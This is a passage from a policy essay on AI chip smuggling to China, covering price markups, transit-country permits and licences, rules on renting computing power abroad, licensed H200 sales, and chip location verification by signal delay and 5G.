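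There is also some dispute about what the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that BIS left out the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is illegal, wherever it was made.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which could provide a test of displacement. Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, an American server builder with a Chinese parent company. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The published totals combine the months before and after Nvidia stopped selling, so monthly figures for each buyer and supplier would be needed to show whether Megaspeed then turned to Aivres or another company.

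### What Chinese prices suggest

Prices avoid some of these problems because dealers have to charge enough to cover both undetected and failed shipments. As in RAND's test for cocaine, a crackdown would barely change the gap between foreign and Chinese prices if smugglers could switch routes at no extra cost. But the gap for Nvidia's eight-chip B300 server grew sharply in 2026.

| When | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price as a multiple |
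|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| Later in 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2 to 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | Not stated; the multiple implies $570,000 to $680,000 | 5 to 6 |

The first two rows come from Reuters, via The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The third uses a Financial Times price reported by Thubron in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which puts the American price at only $400,000. The last comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. These are mostly dealers' quotes, and the November figure is the top of the range, so the markup is known less precisely than the table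 suggests.

In late 2025 the gap was only about $70,000 a server, or $9,000 a chip, which is about twice what Grunewald and Aird had estimated smuggling would cost. The size of the gap also limits how much customs could have been seizing. A smuggler who pays $500,000 for each server and loses one in eight must spend an extra $71,000 for every server delivered, which uses up the whole gap. If smugglers were paying the American price and making money, they were probably losing less than an eighth of their servers across all transport modes.

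By April the markup had reached about $450,000. Four industry sources told Reuters that prices had been climbing since early 2026 but rose sharply after pressure on the grey market. They blamed the shortage on the Super Micro prosecution in March. Switching a shipment from air to sea would cost a few thousand dollars, or perhaps tens of thousands if the delay is expensive. If smugglers could have replaced the lost supply this way, competition should have kept the markup far below $450,000.

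#### Demand, shortages and new rules

Demand for computing in China was also growing quickly. Several Chinese AI companies reported that use of their models rose six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February or March 2026. The hold-up of H200 imports left buyers competing for smuggled B300s.

Strong demand does not fully explain the wider gap, though. If smugglers could have brought in more servers at the same cost per server, higher demand should have increased deliveries, not the markup. A lasting rise in the markup suggests that something limited their supply, which could have been enforcement or a shortage of B300s outside China.

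The official American price may not reflect such a shortage. A buyer quoted $550,000 might have to wait months for delivery, and a smuggler who needs servers immediately may pay a Malaysian reseller much more. The right comparison is with the price smugglers pay in the country where they buy, which the news reports do not give. Without that price, nobody can separate higher smuggling costs from higher purchase costs.

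Older chips also became more expensive, with five-year-old A100 servers tripling in price to as much as $82,000 by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Some Chinese buyers were evidently settling for weaker hardware. That fits a shortage of new smuggled servers, but higher demand alone could also explain it.

The November jump is much weaker evidence about the prosecutions. On 19 November a new American rule restricted large-scale renting of computing power to Chinese companies, and Nvidia then reportedly stopped its partners from shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Chinese companies that could no longer rent abroad may have started bidding for smuggled servers at home. The dealer GPU Mart said the rule had caused a surge in B300 sales, according to Stan (2026), in *US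 moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*.

#### Why a higher price does not give a displacement ratio

Even if enforcement caused all of the increase up to April, the price would not show how many chips it stopped. If a 1% rise in price reduces the number of servers Chinese buyers want by 0.5%, the increase from 4 million to 7 million yuan would cut purchases by about 24%. But if demand at any given price had also grown by 50% over the same months, purchases would have risen by about 13%. Smuggling could therefore have fallen or increased, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price and how much demand grew, and nobody has measured either.

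The prices are still evidence against the idea that smugglers can switch routes at no cost. They suggest that smugglers faced higher costs or a shortage in early 2026, at least for a few months. The markup could shrink again once smugglers set up new supply channels, which may take time. Dealers' prices also don't show how servers arrived, because identical servers sell for the same amount whatever the route or mode of transport.

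### Data that would measure displacement

To measure displacement properly, researchers would need a check that affected one channel from a known date, such as new inspections of air cargo in Kuala Lumpur. They would need to know how many servers were smuggled through that channel and the alternatives before and after the check began. As in the Philippine study, they would also need a comparison group, such as airports with no new inspections.

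Ordinary trade statistics cannot show whether AI chip smuggling has shifted between air, sea and land. American figures separate exports by air from exports by sea, but they combine AI servers with other computers and follow goods only to the first foreign destination. A server flown to Malaysia and then shipped by sea to China would count as air freight. To trace the whole route, researchers would need the air waybill or bill of lading for each leg, with the date, weight, consignee and serial numbers.

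Serial numbers could also remove much of the detection bias. Investigators could collect the serial numbers of servers already in China from dealers' photos, loan documents or data centres, and trace each server back through carriers' records. The chance of finding a server in Shanghai probably depends little on whether it came through a closely watched airport or a neglected port. Gigabyte's search for the GB300 rack shows that a manufacturer can identify the first buyer, though tracing the later legs requires records from resellers and carriers.

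The sample would give each mode's share of smuggling, but researchers would also need the total. Suppose that 1,000 smuggled servers a month reach China before the new inspections, 70% of them by air, and that the air share then drops to 40% while nothing else changes.

| Total after the inspections | By air | By sea and land | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400, down 300 | 600, up 300 | 1 |
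| 850 | 340, down 360 | 510, up 210 | 0.58 |
| 700 | 280, down 420 | 420, up 120 | 0.29 |

The same change in shares could mean that the inspections stopped nothing or stopped 300 servers a month. Telling these cases apart would require an estimate of the total accurate to within a few percent, but the top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom. Monthly sales reports from a panel of large Chinese dealers would help, but smugglers have little reason to cooperate. Investigators could get closer by focusing on one network whose records they have seized, because its order books would show the total and its freight bills the mode of transport.

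## Permits and licences in transit countries

A permit or licence requirement applies to a server whether it travels by plane, ship or truck, so smugglers cannot avoid it just by switching from one to another. They can still route servers through another country or lie on the application, and their customers can rent computing power abroad. Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025, and in November 2026 the United States extended its licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. The American rule also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad.

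### Singapore's fraud case and Malaysia's permit

Singapore acted first, in February 2025, when police and customs officers searched 22 places and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to Dell and Super Micro about who would end up with the servers they were buying. Prosecutors valued the transactions at about $390 million. One of the accused, Li Ming, accounts for about 5,600 chips in Epoch AI's database of alleged smuggling.

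The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said at the time that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. The government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but will act against companies that use deception to evade them. Prosecutors therefore relied on the alleged lies to the suppliers, much as Taiwanese prosecutors later did in Keelung.

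Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a government permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The requirement is based on a clause in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act that requires a company to give 30 days' notice before shipping an unlisted item that it knows or suspects someone will misuse.

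Smugglers are unlikely to give notice, so the permit mainly helps customs officers, who can stop a server that has no permit without first proving that it is going to China. The permit requirement also covers goods in transit, which closes a gap in American law. American law treats goods that only pass through Malaysia as exports to their final destination, so if the papers name Japan, the American licence requirement for Malaysia does not apply, but the Malaysian permit requirement does.

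The clearest signs of enforcement in Malaysia are the seizures of 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 more at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October. It is unclear whether the permit rule helped officers find them. Smugglers evidently kept using Malaysia after the rule took effect, because the GB300 rack that turned up in Shanghai had gone to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

There is little evidence so far that Malaysia's permit pushed smugglers into other countries. The Keelung group used Indonesia and Japan in 2026, but it had planned the Japanese route in February 2025, five months before Malaysia announced the permit. It could have chosen Indonesia because of the permit, though nothing in the reported charges suggests this.

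In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures are most useful together. A data centre that reports importing 1,000 B300 servers, each rated at about 14 kilowatts, should be able to draw about 14 megawatts for them alone. If it never uses more than 5 megawatts, many of the servers are idle or elsewhere.

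Electricity meter readings would expose non-working replicas like those in the Super Micro case, because the replicas would use too little power. An operator could make up the difference by running older servers or even heaters, but would have to pay for the extra electricity every month. The disclosures would not show who uses the chips, however, so a data centre full of genuine servers rented to a Chinese laboratory would look normal.

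### The American rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, American law has required a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The bureau published the rule three days before it took effect, which left little time to ship servers before the requirement began. Shipments already on their way could continue without a licence if they arrived within 30 days, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

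BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). A country with a working permit system should therefore find it easier to get chips. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the American control system.

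Exports to the United Arab Emirates fall under separate terms and need a licence unless everyone involved is on a list of preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

#### The exemption for American companies

Exports to the five countries need no licence if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their parents, any other end users, the destination, and the product with its quantity and computing performance.

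Smugglers could also change the user named in their paperwork. The owner of Earthmade allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Under the new rule, such a shipment would need a licence, but a shipment to an American company's Malaysian branch would not, so a smuggler might claim to be supplying such a branch. BIS could easily disprove that claim by contacting the parent company, but a front company that really is based in the United States would be harder to spot. Alan Hsu's Texas company, for instance, had existed for years before he began buying chips through it.

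The report may also arrive too late to stop a server from being smuggled. For a server shipped on 1 December 2026, the report is due on 4 January 2027. By then, even a slow ship could have delivered the server to Malaysia, and a truck or plane could have taken it away. BIS would still learn which company to investigate. But National Law Review's list of the required details does not include the transport mode, the carrier or the server's serial number. BIS could therefore use the reports to detect a sudden rise in sales to one buyer or country, but not a move from air to sea.

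### The countries outside the list

Several countries in recent smuggling cases are not among the five. The table combines the November rule with the country list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). It applies to buyers with no Chinese parent company.

| Country or territory | Role in recent cases | American licence needed because of the destination? |
|---|---|---|
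| Malaysia and Singapore | Alleged transit points in the Hsu, ALX and Earthmade cases | Yes, since November 2026, unless the recipient is American |
| Thailand | Reported location of Super Micro's customer | Yes, on the same terms |
| Indonesia | Alleged transit point for 50 of the Keelung servers | Yes, on the same terms |
| Vietnam | Transit point in customs records found by C4ADS | Yes, under the 2023 country list |
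| Japan | Alleged transit point in the Keelung case | No |
| India | Transit point in customs records found by C4ADS | No |
| Taiwan | Alleged source of the Keelung servers | No |

Vietnam is therefore a smaller gap in the controls than its absence from the five suggests. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restores the earlier licence requirements for the country groups on the 2023 list. Of the ten likely staging posts that Grunewald and Aird named in 2023, only India, the Philippines and Taiwan still have no such requirement.

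If smugglers respond to the November rule by switching to other transit countries, Japan is an obvious candidate, because the Keelung group had already sent eight servers through it. The rule is too recent to test this. A useful test would compare the change in Taiwan's server exports to Japan, India and the Philippines after November 2026 with the change in its exports to countries that smugglers have no reason to use. Even then, a rise could come from ordinary data centres moving orders out of Malaysia to avoid the paperwork.

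### A longer list or a worldwide licence

BIS can add countries without waiting for Congress. The commerce secretary may designate them after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The list has grown twice, in 2023 and 2026, but the second expansion took three years. The Keelung group allegedly needed about eleven months to get from its first plans to its first shipment, and once it had the servers it changed routes within days.

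The cost model shows why a partial list may achieve so little. Suppose smuggling a server costs $40,000 through Malaysia, $42,000 through Indonesia and $60,000 through Japan, and that a licence requirement adds $50,000 to the cost of any route. (All these figures are made up.)

| Countries that require a licence | Cheapest remaining route | Cost per server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Malaysia | $40,000 | None |
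| Malaysia | Indonesia | $42,000 | $2,000 |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Japan | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| All three | Malaysia | $90,000 | $50,000 |

Adding Japan to the list of countries covered by the licence requirement raises smugglers' costs more than adding the first two countries combined, because it closes the last route that doesn't need a licence. This is the best argument for a worldwide requirement. A list can work nearly as well if the unlisted countries are already expensive to smuggle through, perhaps because their customs officers are good at finding servers. Japan might be one of those countries, but one stopped shipment in Taiwan does not establish that.

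A shorter list also has practical advantages. Most chips going to Japan or Taiwan are for ordinary customers, and Taiwan is where manufacturers build many of the world's AI servers. Requiring a licence for all these chips would give BIS far more applications to review, when it already struggles to fill posts and choose which buyers to check. Governments not on the list may also tighten their own rules to avoid being added, an incentive that would disappear if every country were listed.

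#### Why the AI Diffusion Rule never took effect

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and trusted data centres. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the requirements would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries that the rule treated as second-tier partners. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

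There is therefore no record of how smugglers would have reacted. But the rule had an obvious weakness, because each customer could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. A chip's TPP, the measure used in the original chip controls, is its speed multiplied by its bit length, and the limit applied to the sum across all the chips.

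By National Law Review's figures, a B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so the 1,040 chips in the 130 Keelung servers total about 56 million. Three front companies could have stayed under the limit by each buying a third of the order. Philippine importers split their shipments for the same reason. The November rule has no such allowance for the five countries, so even one chip needs a licence there unless an exemption applies.

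Neither approach reliably stops a smuggler who sets up a convincing false buyer. Nvidia and Super Micro staff visited the site where the Keelung servers were supposed to run and still approved the sale. A licensing officer in Washington who received the same lease and end-user statement would probably have found less to question. A licence requirement forces the smuggler to lie to the American government, which raises the possible punishment, but it stops the shipment only if somebody checks the application properly.

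Since 2023 the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence wherever they were. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced parts of the earlier regulations, so the decision not to enforce it left companies unsure whether this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

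The guidance came a year after the government had said it would not enforce the rule. Nobody has published how many chips exporters sent to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them. If Chinese companies could buy servers for a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence, they had less reason to pay a smuggler. Some of the apparent smuggling through Southeast Asia that year may have been ordinary purchases that the buyers thought were allowed.

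### Renting the chips instead

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access to chips abroad "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. Renting is slower for some tasks, because the company must move its data abroad, and it gives the data centre's owner some control over the work. While renting still appeared to be legal, however, it was much less risky than buying a smuggled server.

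The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh (2026) cites these figures from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If computing power inside China doubled in 2027, rented computing would have to triple for its share of the total to rise from a quarter to a third. The article does not explain how the think tank arrived at the 2027 figure, which may not allow for the new rule.

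Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. If DePue is right, those companies got around the export ban on these chips. They could have done so by renting the chips in Malaysia, without bringing them into China.

#### What 12 million TPP buys

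The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832, and 758 of them exceed the limit. The table shows National Law Review's estimates for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
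|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A company can do a lot below the limit. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. On 757 H100s, the same work would take about five months. Current leading models need far more chip time to train, so the limit is a greater obstacle to training one than to running a finished model for customers.

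BIS also applies a second test, based on its reading of the 2023 rule. A licence is required if a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing power. The two tests leave a gap in large data centres with many customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in a data centre with 10,000 without triggering either test, although renting 700 in a data centre with 1,000 would trigger the second.

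A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s in each of ten large data centres, for 7,000 in all. BIS anticipated this and counts linked data centres as one, including sites that share work over a network. Training a single model across ten sites would link them in this sense, but running separate copies of a finished model for customers in different cities might not. Splitting up the rental should work better for companies that mainly serve users.

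The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. If the limit works abroad, some Chinese customers may try to rent from American companies instead. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreign customers' remote access to controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It was still a proposal when BIS published the November rule.

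#### Whether the limit will hold

BIS enforces the limit by requiring chip suppliers to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to identify them, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The checks must cover indirect ownership and any non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. A data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

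BIS may not have the legal power to limit rentals of computing capacity. It had previously advised that providing such capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act apparently because it thought it needed a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a court rejected the rental limit, Chinese companies could go back to renting wherever data centres already had chips. The licences for the five countries would probably survive, since they concern physical exports.

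If the rental limit holds, it may increase smuggling, because a laboratory that loses 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia still wants the computing power. The dealer GPU Mart reported a surge in B300 sales after the rule, but this is weak evidence, since dealers benefit when buyers expect servers to run out soon. Still, the effect is plausible enough that BIS should not judge the limit only by how much renting falls.

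### Licensed sales to China

The United States has also tried allowing some sales. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the policy to AMD's MI325X and similar chips in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS caps the volume of each product going to China at half the volume that American customers receive. The more powerful B200 and B300 still cannot be sold to China.

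A legal supply could reduce smuggling, because a company that can buy an H200 openly has no reason to pay a dealer extra for a smuggled one. How much smuggling falls depends on price and on what buyers want. The United States charges a 25% tariff on these chips when they enter the country for testing. In late 2025, a smuggled B300 server cost only about 14% more in China than in the United States. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff and smugglers could deliver H200s at a similar markup, the smuggled chip would be cheaper than the legal one.

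Buyers who need the newest hardware may keep smuggling anyway. A B300 has more than three times the TPP of an H200, so a laboratory with limited space and electricity might pay a large premium for it. Smugglers would then carry fewer H200s and more B300s, and anyone counting only smuggled H200s would mistake this displacement between products for success.

The policy has hardly been tested, because Beijing has blocked most of the chips. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's middle estimate. If Beijing released them all at once, the effect on dealers' prices would show how willing buyers are to use an H200 instead of a smuggled B300.

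The dealer Gate of the Era made large sales during the American ban on the H20 in 2025, which fits the idea that a loss of legal supply increases smuggling. However, there are no figures for the same dealer in the months before the ban, and demand was rising anyway.

Even if licensed sales reduce smuggling, they could increase China's total computing power. If 100,000 legal H200s replaced 40,000 smuggled ones, China would end up with 60,000 more chips. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar objection to the H200 policy and expects it to complicate enforcement. An H200 in a Shanghai data centre used to be strong evidence of a violation, but now an investigator must first find out whether that chip arrived under a licence.

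## Checking where the chip is instead of inspecting the shipment

A licence requirement covers every transport mode, but it works only if buyers tell the truth about where the chips will run. A location check tests that claim after delivery. A server that is supposed to be in Malaysia should respond from Malaysia. If it is in Shanghai, it fails the check whether it got there by plane, ship or truck.

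In the earlier made-up example, a crackdown on air cargo cost the smuggler only $12,000 a shipment because he could switch to sea. Suppose failed location checks cost him an average of $50,000 a shipment in fines and lost orders, however the servers travel. Switching to sea would not reduce that cost.

Location checks deter only smugglers who have something to lose. Unlike a seizure, a failed check leaves the servers in China, though it points investigators to whoever bought them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that disappear once the chips have gone. Such a company has no future orders to lose, so a check would do little to deter it unless sellers also vetted new customers carefully.

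### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). The Decoder noted in *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* that the government had not officially confirmed it.

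BusinessDay reports that five other people in the server supply chain knew about trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. The trackers were usually in the packaging. According to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up in* (2025), American investigators have used trackers for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts, and use them in server shipments to build cases against smugglers.

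A tracker can show how a shipment travelled, which the prosecutors' announcements and trade statistics leave out. A box that covers the roughly 2,500 km between Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong in four hours must have flown, while one that takes several days probably went by sea. The tracker also works on foreign legs of the journey, where American officers cannot inspect the goods. If agents tracked several shipments from one network and customs seized one of them, the agents could see whether the next shipment took a different route.

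The trackers cover only selected shipments under investigation, probably because agents need a reason to suspect a shipment, access to the box and time to follow it. Reuters could not determine how often agents used them. If agents mostly suspect forwarders that use air freight, most tracked boxes will travel by air, even if smugglers in general mostly use other routes. A tracker in the packaging also shows only where the box went, and the servers may have been taken out and sent elsewhere.

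### How signal delay limits the distance

Location verification by signal delay needs no device in the box, because the chip itself answers. It works in four steps.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, which the chip uses to sign messages and so prove its identity.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number.
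4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query, the signals have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because routers, winding cables and the chip's own processing add delay. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of where the chip is, while a fast one shows that it is near the server.

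Some links use radio instead of fibre, and radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A regulator who wanted a strict guarantee would have to use that speed, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

The table shows how quickly a chip would have to respond to rule out its being in mainland China, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. The distances are approximate and measured in a straight line to the nearest part of the mainland, counting its coastal islands and Hainan.

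| Location of landmark server | Distance to mainland China | Slowest reply that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Taipei | 180 km | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds |

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, even if the signal travels at the speed of radio waves. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi does not rule out China, because Shenzhen is less than 900 km away. Network delays alone could push a data centre that really is in Hanoi past the 1.4-millisecond limit.

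Adding landmark servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be inside the circle around every server that receives a quick reply. But near a border, the overlap between circles may still include both sides. The method therefore suits Malaysia and Singapore much better than northern Vietnam, and it could hardly distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

### Nvidia's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of this check has already worked on Nvidia's H100. They estimate that developing the firmware, the software built into the chip, costs under $1 million and that running a landmark network costs $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is only about the price of 25 B300 servers in the United States.

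Nvidia has since built its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program that monitors the processors and estimates their location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was exploring ways to include older ones, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in.

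The tool was optional at first, so its users were probably the customers least likely to smuggle anything. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. It will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* explains that the tool will verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

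Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, but Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. The new requirement would presumably apply to a cloud company like Megaspeed, but it might not apply to a company that says it is buying servers for its own use, as Flying Tiger did in the Keelung case. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who fails to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The press coverage also doesn't include an error rate, so it is hard to tell how well the tool would work near a border.

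### A tighter check over 5G

Replies sent over the internet pass through the data centre's own computers and a series of routers, which delay some replies more than others. A landmark server has to accept slow replies to avoid rejecting chips that are where they should be, but a chip farther away may then pass too. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this variation by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the processor and having it reply through a private mobile network at each approved site, run by a licensed carrier.

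An operator could try to make a chip in China appear to be at an approved site by forwarding its signals through that site, but each kilometre of extra cable adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated 1,000 checks at each of 20 sites and measured how often the added delay revealed that the chip was elsewhere.

| Length of extra cable | Share of single checks that fail |
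|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% |
| 50 km | 1% |
| 150 km | 27% |
| 250 km | 99% |
| 300 km or more | 100% |

Ordinary 5G did far worse at detecting extra distance because its reply times varied by about 39 milliseconds, compared with 2.6 in the proposed system. With 1,000 km of extra cable, only 0.4% of its checks failed.

The simulation also shows why a failed check should not disable a chip permanently. By design, an honest chip fails an average of one check in 1,000, and a permanent lock would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. Rajaraman and colleagues instead give the chip a short lease, a permission to compute that each successful check renews. They also flag any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. This rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips and all 20 chips with 100 km of extra cable, typically after 374 checks. At 150 km, 27% of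 checks fail, so a chip would reach nine failures after about 33 checks. In principle, the system could therefore tell a data centre in Hanoi from one just across the border.

These results come from a simulation with one chip in an otherwise empty cell and a clear line of sight to the antenna. A real data centre may have thousands of chips, and nobody has tested how many a cell could handle. Manufacturers would also have to build the radio into new products, so the design would not work for chips already in use.

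### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill by November, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

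The last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final package, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

The Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) requires the mechanism to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the requirement must begin by December 2027.

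The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes spending by chip companies.

The Act does not necessarily require chips to report their location. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text also accepts periodic on-site audits, and Infobae reports that sworn statements from companies would count too. The Commerce Department would choose among these methods. If it chose audits or statements, the law might add little to the end-use checks that the Super Micro defendants allegedly staged. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so owners may have time to prepare for an inspection.

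### Silent chips and older chips

A chip can respond to the delay check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the check therefore cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. It cannot replace an airport inspection, and it provides no information about the route or mode of transport.

One solution is to require buyers to bring their chips online for a first location check by a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery. A smuggler could still send the first servers to China before the deadline. But Super Micro's Southeast Asian customer kept ordering for two years, so missing responses from its first orders could have led Super Micro to refuse the later ones.

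A chip may fail to respond to a location check because it is broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security, so a missing response does not prove smuggling. If a million chips were required to respond and 2% failed to for innocent reasons, BIS would have 20,000 chips to account for, more than ten times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025. Investigators would have to start with the buyers who had the most unresponsive chips and use video calls to resolve the easier cases.

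Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. Nvidia did not find 37% of Megaspeed's imports at Megaspeed's sites. If that share of a buyer's chips had gone to China, the chance that the buyer still had all of ten randomly chosen chips would be about 1%.

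Return requests work for chips that are switched off and for older models without location software. They would also disrupt data centres very little, because operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s. But BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and US embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

These proposals would not locate the chips already in China unless their owners cooperated. Nvidia could offer the software for older models, but the operator of a Chinese data centre with smuggled H100s has no reason to install it.

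### False answers and the fear of remote control

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, calls the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could comply, according to Infobae. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

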